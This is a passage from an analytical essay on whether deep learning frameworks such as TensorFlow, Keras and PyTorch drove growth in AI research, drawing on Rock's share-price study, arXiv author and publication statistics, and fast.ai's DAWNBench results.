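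Outside demand is harder to compare. Microsoft sold more than 8 million Kinects in two months, and Furman and Teodoridis acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the device from that of the attention it received. But that attention came with the device, whereas deep learning was already growing, and already had Theano, when Caffe, Keras and TensorFlow appeared. A researcher who took up Keras in 2015 could have kept using Theano with more difficulty, while an outsider in 2010 had no cheap substitute for Kinect. The gain from each later framework is therefore likely to be smaller than Kinect's and harder to detect. The open release of TensorFlow in 2015 is the closest equivalent because it also has a specific date.

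The outsiders in the main estimates had at least three publications and worked in computer science or electrical engineering. Many of the people who took up deep learning were students with no publications, closer to the first-time authors whom Furman and Teodoridis could only count. The Kinect result most likely to hold for the deep learning frameworks is that outsiders gained more than insiders, who also gained something. The sizes of those gains probably don't carry over. They are also measured in papers and citations, which don't show whether machines became better at following a moving hand.

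## The open release of TensorFlow in 2015

Google made TensorFlow free for anyone to use on 9 November 2015. The company had developed it for its own products and research, out of a project called DistBelief that began in 2011, and outsiders had expected Google to keep such important software to itself. Like the Kinect hack, the release was unexpected and happened on a known date, which makes it useful to economists studying its effects. The economist Daniel Rock has used it to study whether a framework made deep learning skill less scarce.

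TensorFlow is a weaker test than Kinect because free alternatives already existed and the field was already growing. *A Tour of TensorFlow* (2016) found that it performed worse than those alternatives at first. Its advantages were stability, good documentation and the ability to run the same program on anything from a phone to a group of linked machines. Unlike Microsoft with Kinect, Google also wanted the attention of the researchers whose field the tool would affect. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought at the time that Google hoped to attract developers and new staff. If a company releases a tool because a field is booming, some of the people who enter the field afterwards would have come anyway.

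### Why cheaper skill would raise share prices

Rock (2022), in *Engineering value*, begins with a worker who is deciding whether to learn deep learning. In his model, learning costs 1/θ, where θ (theta) is the worker's ability, so abler people learn more cheaply. A worker learns the skill if it adds more to their pay than it costs, and is indifferent when

w₁ − w₀ = 1/θ*

Here w₁ is pay with the skill, w₀ is pay without it, and θ* is the ability at which the gain from learning equals the cost. Everyone above θ* learns the skill. If pay stays the same, a tool that halves the cost of learning also halves θ*, so less able people learn too. As they enter the market, the extra pay for the skill falls, which moves θ* part of the way back up. The market ends up with more skilled people, each earning less extra pay.

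This equation describes the entry channel, including the decline in average talent that Bloom and colleagues suggested. But higher pay also lowers θ*, so a rise in the number of people with a skill could come from a better tool or from stronger demand by employers. The clearest way to tell is to look at pay, because a better tool should reduce the premium for the skill and stronger demand should raise it.

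Rock had no detailed pay data, so he looked at share prices. Suppose an online retailer has spent years collecting customer records and building a product recommendation system, and expects to need 20 deep learning engineers at $300,000 a year each. If a new tool leads investors to expect pay of $250,000, the system will cost $1 million a year less to run. An investor who discounts future money at 10% a year values that permanent saving at $10 million, so the retailer's market value should rise by that amount at once. A rival with no records or system gains little, because it would still have to pay for both. Rock therefore predicted that cheaper talent would raise the value of firms that had already invested in AI relative to firms that hadn't.

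The prediction doesn't distinguish very well between more engineers and faster engineers. If TensorFlow let one engineer do the work of two, each piece of work would also become cheaper, and the retailer's shares could rise even if no new engineers entered the field. Rock considers the effect of faster engineers on market value ambiguous, because they could demand more pay.

### What Rock measured

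Rock used LinkedIn data to count the AI skills that employees of each publicly traded firm had listed by each quarter from 2014 to 2017. The data included about 52 million skill records and 180 million job records. He took the firms' financial figures from Compustat, a database of company accounts, and excluded Google.

LinkedIn users write their own profiles, and Rock acknowledges that some exaggerate, many leave things out, and job seekers keep their profiles more up to date than others. Publicity about TensorFlow may also have prompted people to list skills they already had. Listings of deep learning skills on the site climbed rapidly from late 2015, but the number of people able to do the work may have climbed less.

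He then used difference-in-differences to compare how market value changed at firms with more and fewer AI skills. He controlled for fixed differences between firms, each firm's assets, and its employees' total years of education. In some versions he also controlled for other skills, such as cloud computing and advertising. For two of the comparisons, he used a variant that gives more weight to the firms and quarters that best match the AI firms before the release.

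| Comparison | Estimated gain in market value |
|---|---|
| Each 1% more AI skills, all firms | $7.2–11.2 million |
| Each 1% more AI skills, without the fifth of firms that had the most | $3.1–3.3 million |
| Firms with any AI skills (605 firms) | $1.6 billion per firm |
| Firms with any deep learning skills (60 firms) | $14.3 billion per firm |

The gain appeared at about the time of the release, with no obvious trend beforehand. Rock found no link between AI skills and firms' productivity in those years, so he concluded that investors were pricing in cheaper talent in the future. Firms whose employees did work that machine learning might take over did not gain, and they seemed to lose value towards the end of the period. Rock repeated the analysis for skills that TensorFlow should not have affected much, such as management, linear regression and A/B testing (testing two versions of a product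 on different customers). None of these showed a clear jump as deep learning did, although Rock concedes that the deep learning jump might be noise, because so few people had listed the skill before the release.

### A gain of $860 billion

At $14.3 billion per firm, the total across the 60 firms would be about $860 billion. Even at the bottom of the 95% confidence range, about $4.7 billion per firm, it would be $280 billion. That seems far too much for one free library that had several free alternatives.

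One likely reason is that Rock measures gains in dollars. A company worth $300 billion that grows by 10% adds as much as 100 companies worth $3 billion each growing at the same rate. The firms with the most AI skills included some of the most valuable ones, so anything else that raised the value of large technology companies in 2016 and 2017 could end up in the estimate. Leaving out the top fifth of AI firms cuts the effect by more than half and makes it only marginally significant. The estimate holds up when Rock controls for recent growth in market value, which should account for some of the enthusiasm for AI shares but can't account for all of it.

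Investor enthusiasm is hard to distinguish from the effect of cheaper talent, because both would raise share prices without changing current output. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026), a study of how AI staff move between listed firms, finds the same gap between valuation and earnings a decade later. It offers the explanation that firms may gain access to talent while they are still investing and before their earnings respond. It also cautions that changes in a firm's strategy or prospects may affect both its place in the talent network and its performance.

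Rock doesn't claim to have shown that TensorFlow was the cause. His figures are quarterly, and he notes that any quarter may contain other news about AI. In the months after the release, a group of investors and researchers founded OpenAI (December 2015), and AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go (March 2016). Rock concludes that the release, "or a concurrent shock", made AI skills easier to acquire. As evidence of such a shock, he cites skill listings on LinkedIn, Google searches for deep learning, and activity on GitHub, where programmers share code. But searches measure interest, which would have risen after AlphaGo even without a new tool.

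### Who took up the frameworks

By the end of 2015, seven weeks after its release, TensorFlow had more stars on GitHub (a kind of bookmark) than Theano, Caffe or scikit-learn, a popular library for simpler machine learning. Keras has the longest series of user figures. Chollet (2017) reported that it had grown from one user to 100,000 in the two years to March 2017. Later figures were over 200,000 in November 2017 (Keras documentation), over 250,000 in July 2018 (Chollet, speaking to PyImageSearch) and over a million by late 2021 (Analytics India Magazine).

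These figures come mostly from Keras's developers, and none comes with a definition of a user. They also don't fit easily with Chollet's estimate, in the 2017 edition of his book, that tens of thousands of people were working on deep learning. Most Keras users must have been doing something else, such as taking a course or adding an image classifier to an app. Chollet claimed that Keras had made researchers more productive and opened the field to thousands of people with no experience of machine learning. The number of users doesn't show how much Keras did of each. The Register's *Machine learning newbs* (2017), which pitched Keras to beginners who found TensorFlow too hard, also mentioned that it saved researchers time in setting up experiments.

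Research papers give a narrower view, but the people who write them are certainly researchers. For *The State of Machine Learning Frameworks in 2019* (The Gradient, 2019), Horace He, a student who had just interned on the PyTorch team, searched conference papers for the names of the two main frameworks, excluding papers that mentioned both or had an author at Google or Facebook.

| Conference | PyTorch, 2018 | PyTorch, 2019 | TensorFlow, 2018 | TensorFlow, 2019 |
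|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR (computer vision) | 82 | 280 | 116 | 125 |
| NAACL (language) | 12 | 66 | 34 | 21 |
| ACL (language) | 26 | 103 | 34 | 33 |
| ICLR (general) | 24 | 70 | 54 | 53 |
| ICML (general) | 23 | 69 | 40 | 53 |
| Total | 167 | 588 | 278 | 285 |

PyTorch's share of these papers rose from 38% to 67% in one year. He concluded that researchers were abandoning TensorFlow, but the number of TensorFlow papers hardly changed, so on balance PyTorch's 421 extra papers came from elsewhere. Some presumably came from newcomers, some from people who had used another framework or had never named one, and some from people who were writing more papers. He explains PyTorch's appeal to researchers mainly by how quickly they could put a new idea into code, so a framework can spread fast for reasons that have little to do with new researchers entering the field.

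Employers were slower to switch to PyTorch. In 2018–2019, He counted 1,541 new job listings for TensorFlow and 1,437 for PyTorch. Rock cites figures showing that machine learning's share of all job postings rose from 0.1% in 2013 to 0.5% in 2020. But the rise began well before TensorFlow. The Atlanta Fed's *Recent Trends in Demand for AI Skills* (2024) shows American demand climbing steadily from 2010. *AI and Services-Led Growth* (Copestake, Marczinek and colleagues, 2023) found near-exponential growth in demand in India's services sector from 2016. Tambe (2025) found that employers increasingly asked for skill with algorithms from experts in other subjects as well as from IT specialists. One would expect this if frameworks had made the skill easier to learn, though employers may have wanted it anyway.

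### Tools, pay and excitement

Job postings measure demand for a skill, so they can't show whether it became less scarce. Pay is a better guide. *The demand for AI skills in the labor market* (Alekseeva, Azar and colleagues, 2021) found that American vacancies asking for AI skills from 2010 to 2019 offered 11% more than others at the same firm. The premium was 5% within the same job title, according to the highlights reproduced by Job Market Monitor (2022). In 2018, more than two years after TensorFlow's release, some leading AI scientists were earning over $1 million a year. AI skills therefore stayed scarce enough to command extra pay, which suggests that demand largely kept up with supply. TensorFlow could still have held pay below what it would otherwise have been, but a single premium for the whole decade can't show whether it did.

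Other evidence suggests that money and the success of deep learning itself also shaped who did AI research. Ahmed and Wahed (2020) analysed 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences, using the unexpected success of deep learning in 2012 as their starting point. They found that large technology firms and elite universities increased their presence at the major AI conferences after 2012, and that the gains among universities went mainly to the world's top 50. If a lack of software had been the main obstacle, free frameworks should have helped poorer universities at least as much. Ahmed and Wahed attribute the gap to unequal access to computing power. Their study covers only prestigious conferences, though, and poorer universities may have entered the field through less selective ones.

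*A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact* (2025) also estimates large effects of deep learning on the number of papers, in machine learning and elsewhere in AI. Its estimates cover deep learning as a whole, including the frameworks, hardware and hiring that came with it.

Even perfect data would not let us divide the newcomers neatly between causes. In Rock's model, halving the cost of learning and doubling the extra pay together cut θ* to a quarter, and many of the people who then enter would have stayed out if either change had been missing. A student who heard about AlphaGo and then managed to train a network in Keras fits both explanations. We can answer a narrower question, which is how many fewer people would have come without the tool, given the same excitement and pay.

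Two kinds of evidence could help with that. One is a yearly series of the pay premium alongside the number of people with the skill. The vacancy data that Alekseeva and colleagues used covers the right years, so somebody could probably compile most of the series. The other is daily share prices. The release surprised other firms, so the effect Rock describes should have appeared within days, months before the Lee Sedol match. But investors may have taken longer to see what the release meant, so the lack of an immediate price change would be inconclusive.

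The best evidence would probably come from comparing programmers with different skills. Excitement and high pay reached every programmer in 2015, but a framework helped those who knew only Python much more than those already fluent in C++ and in programming graphics chips. If the Python programmers entered deep learning much faster than the others after the release, but not before it, TensorFlow would be a good explanation.

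*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) shows that GitHub records can support a study of this general kind. It finds that language model researchers in universities and companies became more active after Meta released its model LLaMA in 2023. But the sample includes only people who were already contributing, so it can show whether they sped up but not whether new people joined the field. The comparison group was programmers on projects unrelated to AI, who had not shared in that year's excitement about language models, so that excitement may account for some of the difference. The study disclaims strong causal conclusions.

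The closest evidence on TensorFlow seems to come from interviews. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) describes Langenkamp and Yue's interviews with users of open-source machine learning software. They concluded that the software had created common standards and helped the user base grow. They interviewed people who already used the tools, so they could not include anyone who was excited about deep learning in 2015, tried TensorFlow and gave up.

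## The growth in computer science papers, 2010 to 2025

Publication records also miss the people who gave up on a framework, but they cover hundreds of thousands who went on to do research, and they show how much each of them published. The number of computer science papers posted to arXiv each year rose about twelvefold between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025. Li and colleagues trace nearly all of this growth to an increase in the number of authors. This fits the entry channel, though easier tools are only one of the reasons more people might have come.

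### Counting papers and people

The study uses three sources, which cover papers at different stages. Li and colleagues counted all 852,481 arXiv preprints from 2010 to 2025 that carried at least one of the site's 40 computer science labels. They took about 5.1 million journal articles and conference papers from DBLP, a computer science bibliography. They also counted every submission, including rejected ones, from 2017 to 2025 to ICLR, one of the main deep learning conferences.

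Researchers are harder to count than papers because one person may sign as Maria Garcia and later as M. Garcia-Lopez, while dozens of people may sign as Wei Wang. Li and colleagues first standardised accents, capitals and punctuation. In DBLP, they merged two spellings only if at least two publications supported the match. They also looked up newcomers to arXiv in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, to see whether they had published elsewhere. They matched newcomers by shared identifier where one existed, and otherwise mostly by bibliographic evidence and sometimes with a model that compares publication histories. They found a match for 96% of newcomers. The cleaning lowered the number of computer science authors in 2025 by only 1.4% compared with the raw names.

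Splitting one person into two authors lowers the number of papers per author, while merging two people into one raises it. Fanelli and Larivière (2016), in *Researchers’ Individual Publication Rate Has Not Increased in a Century*, point out that wrong merges become more common as science grows, because more people share the same name. They reduced the problem by studying only authors with at least three initials. Wrong merges make output per person seem to rise, so they don't seriously threaten a finding that it didn't rise. They matter more for claims about individuals.

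### The split

Li and colleagues average three years at each end, 2010–2012 and 2023–2025, because a single odd year could distort the result. They use the geometric mean, which amounts to averaging the logarithms, so that the contributions of authors and of papers per author still add up exactly to the growth in papers.

The published growth rates imply that computer science papers on arXiv grew 12.2-fold and authors 14.3-fold, while fractional papers per author fell by 15%. In natural logarithms, the growth in papers (2.50) equals the growth in authors (2.66) minus the fall in papers per author (0.16). Growth in the number of authors therefore accounts for 2.66 divided by 2.50, or 106%, of the logarithmic growth in papers.

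| Papers | Years compared | Authors' share, fractional | Authors' share, first-author |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science on arXiv | 2010–12 and 2021–23 | 107.8% | 99.1% |
| AI fields on arXiv | 2010–12 and 2023–25 | 102.7% | 97.4% |
| All computer science on arXiv | 2022 and 2025 | 98.9% | 91.1% |
| DBLP | 2010–12 and 2021–23 | 134.0% | 105.1% |
| ICLR submissions | 2017 and 2025 | 101.4% | not calculated |

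The AI fields are eight arXiv categories, including machine learning, computer vision, language and robotics. They accounted for 70.5% of the growth in computer science papers on arXiv, and the number of AI papers grew roughly 42-fold. An increase in the number of first authors accounts for 97.4% of the growth in AI papers, and higher output per person accounts for the other 2.6%. Because the overall growth was so large, that 2.6% means the average first author in AI wrote about 10% more papers a year at the end of the period than at the beginning.

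ICLR gives the simplest version of the result. Submissions rose 23.9-fold between 2017 and 2025, and the number of people submitting rose 25.0-fold.

Output per person contributes most to the growth in papers between 2022 and 2025, when the first-author share of authors drops to 91.1%. ChatGPT came out at the start of that period, but the split can't show whether it had anything to do with the change.

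### Who was still there four years later

The totals don't show how many of the same people posted papers in both 2021 and 2025. Li and colleagues sorted everyone who posted a computer science paper on arXiv in either year by whether they also posted one in the other. The last two columns below are Li and colleagues' head counts multiplied by their averages.

| Group | Authors | Papers each, 2021 | Papers each, 2025 | All papers, 2021 | All papers, 2025 |
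|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First arXiv paper after 2021 | 203,928 | – | 0.328 | – | 66,900 |
| Back after a gap in 2021 | 36,574 | – | 0.493 | – | 18,000 |
| Active in both years | 68,081 | 0.699 | 0.988 | 47,600 | 67,300 |
| Active in 2021 only | 87,539 | 0.342 | – | 29,900 | – |

The number of active authors rose from about 156,000 to 309,000, although more than half of the original group posted nothing in 2025. Two thirds of the authors in 2025 had arrived since 2021. Turnover is also high in formal publications. *Analyzing the State of Computer Science Research with the DBLP Discovery Dataset* (Küll, 2022) found that about 1.38 million people published in DBLP's computer science venues between 2016 and 2020, and that 59% of them had not appeared there before.

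Average fractional output across all authors barely changed, from 0.50 papers in 2021 to 0.49 in 2025, even though people who were active in both years increased theirs by 41.3%. Many newcomers had joined, and they held the average down because each produced, on average, about a third as much in 2025 as a continuing author.

Continuing authors together published about 19,700 more papers, or 26% of the net increase between the two years. If their output had stayed at the 2021 level, the total would have grown by 71% instead of 96%. Under the identity, essentially the whole increase comes from the number of authors, but when individuals are followed over time, about a quarter of it comes from people who published more than before.

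Better tools probably account for less than a quarter of the growth. Someone who was a first-year doctoral student in 2021 might be running a small group by 2025, and would publish more even with the same software. Researchers may also have started posting a larger share of their papers on arXiv. The same figure for 2017–2021, or for mathematicians, would help show how much of the 41% is ordinary, but Li and colleagues follow individuals only in computer science and compare only 2021 with 2025.

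### Unequal gains

The 41% average also doesn't show how differently authors fared. Li and colleagues ranked authors by their output in 2018–2020 and divided them into twenty equal groups to compare people with similar starting output. Within each group they calculated the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same output and approaches 1 when one person has all of it. Among authors active in both 2021 and 2025, the coefficient rose in all twenty groups, under both fractional and first-author counting.

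In the top group by fractional output, 56% of people published more in 2025 than in 2021 and 43% published less. The group's mean output rose by about a third, but its median rose by less than a tenth. Among the people who had led the most papers, the mean number of first-author papers also rose by about a third, while the median stayed at two a year. Output at the 90th percentile rose by two thirds.

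The most productive authors in 2025 were the 2,512 people with more than four fractional papers. Someone who appears on twenty papers with five authors each has exactly four fractional papers. These people were under 1% of authors and accounted for about 11% of papers. Most of them had been active in 2021 with four fractional papers or fewer, so they had increased their output since then.

Shared names could exaggerate these gains. If ten people called Wei Wang posted papers in 2021 and twenty did in 2025, imperfect name matching could turn them into one very productive author who doubled his output. This error would have the largest effect in the group with the largest apparent gains. The published checks deal mainly with the number of authors and the links to outside profiles, so it's hard to say how often it happens.

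Taken at face value, the figures fit better with a tool that a minority uses well, or with some other advantage that a minority has, than with a tool that makes everyone faster, which would have raised the median too. Li and colleagues suggest that the causes may be unequal access to advanced models and computing, and differences in skill at using them, but they don't test these explanations.

### Larger teams

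Between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025, the average computer scientist on arXiv went from appearing on 1.54 papers a year to 2.36, a rise of 53%. The average number of authors per paper rose by 80%, from 2.64 to 4.75. Whole and fractional counting disagree about output per person because team size grew faster than appearances per person. The choice of method doesn't change the larger result, because even a 53% rise is small beside a fourteenfold rise in the number of people.

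Team size also grew faster than papers per person in other subjects. Leibel (2026), in *More Papers, Not More Output*, studied early-career researchers at Western institutions in five fields, including chemistry, engineering and health sciences, but not computer science. The main analysis compares the first ten years of publishing for people who started in the late 1990s and people who started in the early 2010s. Depending on the field, the later group had 22% to 46% more papers and 39% to 62% more authors on each paper. After dividing credit for each paper among its authors, Leibel found that output per researcher changed by between minus 9% and plus 8%. The only gain, in chemistry and materials science, disappeared under other reasonable choices of data and method. Deep learning frameworks can't have caused this pattern among researchers who mostly worked on other things, so they are probably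 not the main reason for it in computer science either.

Leibel objects to equal shares of credit because the first author usually does most of the work. The alternative rule gives the first of four authors about 52% and the last author, often the supervisor, about 27%. The choice of rule matters for a study of young researchers, who are often first authors, but it doesn't change the average across everybody, which is the number of papers divided by the number of people.

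Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, analysed 17 million journal articles and found that the average computer science paper had 2.6 authors in 2000 and 4.6 in 2024. Across all subjects, fractional output per author fell by about 10% between 2000 and 2020. (They report a steeper fall since then, but their database is slow to pick up recent papers.) They suspect that part of the fall comes from gift authorship, which means listing people who contributed little. Their argument assumes that better software and communication have made up for the extra work of coordinating a larger team. If they haven't, output per author would fall even without gift authorship.

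Gift authorship would inflate the number of active authors, since a person whose only credit is a gift still counts as one. Li and colleagues found that 57% of authors in their first year on arXiv in 2025 had credit for less than a quarter of a paper, up from 47% in 2021. Nearly all the authors at that level had a single computer science paper with at least five authors. Some of them may have contributed nothing, though a student who ran one set of experiments would get the same credit. Counting only first authors avoids most of the problem, because people rarely give away the first place, and growth in the number of lead authors still accounts for 97.4% of the growth in AI papers.

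Teams may also have grown because papers now contain more work. Leibel cites a study of the life sciences which found that articles from 2013 had more figures, and far more supplementary material, than articles from the early 1990s. If the same is true of machine learning, a paper count would miss much of any gain in researchers' speed. A framework that halves the time an experiment takes might lead a researcher to write twice as many papers. It might equally lead her to put twice as many experiments into each paper, especially if reviewers come to expect them, and then her number of papers per year would stay the same. I think this is the biggest weakness of using papers to measure speed, and no rule for counting them fixes it.

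*Position*, a critique of AI conferences by Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025), reports that output per person in AI more than doubled in ten years, to over 4.5 papers a year, almost the opposite of what Li and colleagues found. The two results are compatible because *Position* divides the AI papers recorded in CSRankings, a ranking of computer science departments, by the number of faculty members who work on AI. The denominator leaves out doctoral students and company researchers. If a professor goes from four students to eight, and each student writes one paper a year, the professor's figure doubles although nobody works any faster. The number of AI faculty nearly doubled over the decade, while the number of ICLR authors rose 25-fold in eight years, so most of the new authors must not have been professors. The figure may be about right as a measure of how many papers each professor has to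 supervise.

### New to arXiv or new to research

Between 2010 and 2023, the yearly number of computer science papers on arXiv rose 12.3-fold, while the number of formal publications in DBLP only doubled. Part of the gap comes from more researchers posting preprints. Over the same years, the proportion of active DBLP authors with a preprint on arXiv rose by 25 percentage points.

The fourteenfold growth in arXiv authors greatly exaggerates how many people entered the field, because about three quarters of the people who joined arXiv's computer science section had already published elsewhere. A researcher who had published in journals for ten years and posted her first preprint in 2019, for example, counts as a new arXiv author. ICLR's growth is a similarly flawed measure because it includes people who used to submit to other conferences.

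DBLP is a better guide to the size of the whole subject. Its figures imply that papers grew about 1.7-fold and authors about 2.1-fold between 2010–2012 and 2021–2023, so the increase in authors accounts for 134% of the growth in papers. The main conclusion therefore holds without preprints, but there is much less growth to explain.

Every source has a less obvious flaw, because its count of active authors in a year depends partly on how fast people work. Suppose 100 researchers each write one paper alone every two years. In any year, 50 of them are active and write 50 papers. If a new tool doubles their speed, all 100 are active every year and write 100 papers. Papers per active author stays at one, so under the identity the whole increase counts as growth in authors, although nobody has joined the field.

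Existing researchers publishing more often can't explain most of the growth on arXiv. Someone who used to publish every third year can at most triple their contribution to the yearly head count, by publishing every year. Authors who returned after a gap were also only 12% of those active in 2025. But the effect could account for a substantial part of the twofold growth in DBLP. Counting authors over five-year periods instead of single years would test this, because it would catch most occasional authors whether or not they had sped up.

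### Mathematics and physics as a comparison

Search engines, online meetings and language models reached researchers in every subject, but deep learning frameworks mattered much more in AI than in mathematics. If the frameworks made AI researchers faster, output per author should have grown more, or fallen less, in AI than in mathematics and physics, which Li and colleagues measured in the same way as AI. The table compares 2010–2012 with 2023–2025, and its multiples for papers and authors are calculated from Li and colleagues' growth rates.

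| arXiv field | Papers | Authors | Appearances per author | Team size | Fractional papers per author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI fields | ×42 | ×46 | +69.5% | +87.2% | −9.5% |
| All computer science | ×12 | ×14 | +53.1% | +80.0% | −14.9% |
| Mathematics | ×2.1 | ×2.6 | +3.7% | +25.4% | −17.3% |
| Physics | ×1.6 | ×2.2 | +17.7% | +55.4% | −24.3% |

Output per author fell in every field, but least in AI, where it dropped by 9.5%. If it had followed the path of mathematics, it would have dropped by 17.3%. AI therefore ended up about 9% ahead relative to mathematics, and about 20% ahead relative to physics. These are rough estimates of the contribution of faster researchers over thirteen years, and they are tiny next to the growth in the number of authors, which accounts for 97% of the difference in growth between AI and mathematics papers.

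Physics is the less suitable comparison. Leibel excluded both subjects from the study of early-career researchers, partly because some areas of physics have enormous collaborations and partly because papers in both subjects often list authors alphabetically. Alphabetical order makes first-author counting useless in these subjects, but it doesn't affect fractional counting. Enormous collaborations do affect it, because they lower physicists' fractional output for reasons unrelated to AI. I would therefore put more weight on the 9%.

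The 9% lead over mathematics could be too high or too low. Physicists and mathematicians were heavy users of arXiv long before 2010, whereas computer scientists were still taking it up. Someone who used to post half of her papers and now posts all of them looks twice as productive, which inflates AI's lead. But AI also took in far more beginners, who lower its average. Among continuing authors, the lead could be much larger than 9%, as the 41.3% gain in computer science after 2021 suggests. The comparison also misses any gain in speed that led to longer papers rather than more of them, and it is somewhat blurred because papers with labels from both fields are counted in both.

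### The same pattern before 2012

Output per author in computer science was already falling before deep learning tools such as Theano were widely used. Blackburn, McKinley and Xie (2019), in *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science*, examined the conference and workshop proceedings of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) from 1990 to 2012. The number of papers a year rose from 2,650 to 14,521, and the number of authors from 4,865 to 35,725. They estimate annual growth at 9.3% for papers and 10.6% for authors. By the formula that Li and colleagues use, growth in the number of authors accounts for 117% of the growth in papers.

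The average number of authors on a paper rose from 2.1 to 3.4 over those years. The average author's output rose from 1.2 papers a year to 1.4, but the median author's fractional output fell from half a paper to a third. To check whether students who publish once and leave caused this decline, Blackburn and colleagues repeated the calculation for established authors, whose papers spanned at least five years, and found the same drop.

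The ratio of papers to authors fell from 0.54 to 0.41 in the ACM data, or a little over 1% a year, and by about 1.5% a year in DBLP from 2010 to 2023. If the frameworks had made computer scientists in general much faster at producing papers, one would expect that decline to slow or reverse, and it did neither. The ratio fell more slowly in the AI fields on arXiv, by under 1% a year, which is again consistent with a small gain.

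Surprisingly, there is no sign that the number of authors in computer science as a whole grew faster once deep learning became easy to try. It grew by 10.6% a year in the ACM proceedings before 2012, and by about 7% a year in DBLP between 2010–2012 and 2021–2023, the period in which the frameworks spread. The two databases cover different publications, so the apparent slowdown may not be real. The number of AI authors on arXiv, meanwhile, grew by about 34% a year. More preprinting accounts for some of that. Much of the rest may be computer scientists who were already publishing and switched to AI, in which case deep learning gained researchers partly at the expense of the subjects they left. Chen and colleagues found that the number of faculty in systems and theory fell between 2023 and 2024, and they suggest that AI may be drawing people away.

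## Newcomers to deep learning

Experienced computer scientists have made up a shrinking share of the people who join arXiv's computer science section. Between 2010 and 2024, the number of people posting their first computer science paper on arXiv each year grew 6.9-fold among those who had already published in computer science elsewhere, 19.9-fold among those who had published only in other subjects, and 20.9-fold among those for whom Li and colleagues found no earlier publications. Experienced computer scientists were still the largest group over the period as a whole.

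The growth in complete beginners is probably somewhat smaller than it looks, because preprints have become more common. A doctoral student in 2010 might have published two conference papers before she first posted on arXiv, and so counted as experienced, whereas a student in 2024 was more likely to post her first paper and count as a beginner. This affects the figure for people from other subjects less, though they may also have begun to post more of their work.

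### Applying deep learning or advancing it

In 2024, 26,104 newcomers had published only outside computer science. Of these, 39.6% came from the life sciences and medicine, 35.3% from engineering, 8.3% from physics and astronomy, and 3.2% from mathematics.

If a cardiologist trains a standard network on heart scans and files her paper under computer vision, she counts as a newcomer to computer science, even though her findings are mostly about hearts. A physicist who works out how deep a network can be before it stops learning has contributed to deep learning itself. Li and colleagues don't separate the two kinds of work, and their figures cover all of computer science, including subjects that have little to do with neural networks.

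The newcomers' earlier fields suggest that most of them were applying deep learning. Three quarters came from medicine, the life sciences and engineering, where researchers usually have their own data and questions. Physics and mathematics, whose methods carry over most easily to the theory of neural networks, supplied only about 3,000 people. This is a guess based on job histories. Some engineers come from signal processing or control, which are close to machine learning, and a medical researcher may design a new network because the standard one fails on her scans. Reading a few hundred papers by the 2024 newcomers, and noting whether each offers a machine learning method or a finding about another subject, could give a better estimate.

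In the knowledge production function, L is the labour that goes into improving algorithms. It excludes newcomers who only apply existing methods, such as a cardiologist whose results count as progress in medicine. If most newcomers were of this kind, L grew much less than the number of authors, and counting them all would make research productivity in deep learning look worse than it was.

### Who published again

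Li and colleagues also followed people who published their first computer science paper, on arXiv or elsewhere, between 2010 and 2022. They compared newcomers who had at least one co-author with an earlier computer science paper to those whose co-authors were all also newcomers.

| | With an established co-author | Newcomers only |
|---|---|---|
| People | 158,870 | 15,331 |
| Published again within three years | 70.7% | 51.5% |
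| Published in the third year | 41.4% | 27.7% |
| Average share of the next three years with a paper | 45.1% | 30.3% |

About 91% of these newcomers entered alongside an "established" researcher, a label that can apply to a second-year student with one earlier paper. The gap of 19 percentage points in return rates is too large to ignore, but it doesn't measure the effect of mentoring. Three cardiologists who write one paper about heart scans and go back to the clinic count as newcomers who did not return, although they may never have meant to stay. A doctoral student with a supervisor has several years of funding and a group that will put her name on later papers. Both differences would produce a gap even if the supervisor taught her nothing.

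Most people, then, entered the field by writing papers with somebody already in it, and frameworks didn't change that. Three less conventional routes show more clearly what newcomers got from software and what they got from people. The accounts of these routes come from organisers and participants, who had reasons to be pleased with the results, and none follows the people who dropped out.

### fast.ai and DAWNBench

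fast.ai is a small non-profit that teaches deep learning and writes a software library, fastai, on top of PyTorch. In 2018 it offered an open online course and one in person at the University of San Francisco. Students could also join a study group, free to anyone, that met every day to work on projects.

That April the study group entered DAWNBench, a Stanford competition, ten days before it closed. Petrik (2018), in *DAWNBench v1 Deep Learning Benchmark Results*, describes it as the first competition to measure the time and cost of training a network to a set accuracy. One test required 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles, and the leading entry at the time took a little over an hour. According to Howard (2018) in *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25*, the group reached the target in about 15 minutes by using super-convergence, a way of training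 that slowly raises the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) to unusually high values. A smaller network took 10 minutes. Ben Johnson, a fast.ai student working independently, reached six minutes on one chip, and the group then got below three by using eight.

Stanford DAWN's official results include a fast.ai run that took 6 minutes 45 seconds and cost $0.26. One of Stanford's own baselines took 11 hours and cost $10.64, but it used a much older chip. Another baseline, on a newer chip that still wasn't the one fast.ai used, took three and a half hours, so a good part of the hundredfold gap in time was due to hardware.

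The group also trained a network on ImageNet to the required 93% accuracy in about three hours on a single rented machine. In August, a team of three cut this to 18 minutes, for about $40, by linking 16 rented machines with 128 chips in total. Google's entry had taken around half an hour on 128 of its own chips. Howard (2018), in *Now anyone can train Imagenet in 18 minutes*, claimed the record only for publicly available hardware, because the Chinese company Tencent had already done it in under seven minutes with 2,048 chips.

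Newcomers did much of the work behind these contributions. Sylvain Gugger, a student on the course, had a working version of super-convergence within 24 hours of the class discussing it. Brett Koonce ran the experiments that found good settings for eight chips, and Andrew Shaw wrote the software that rented a machine, trained a model on it and shut it down again. Howard credits PyTorch and fastai for the quick turnaround. He had written much of fastai and wanted people to use it, but his explanation seems right, since it's hard to imagine students doing the same in ten days with C++ and CUDA.

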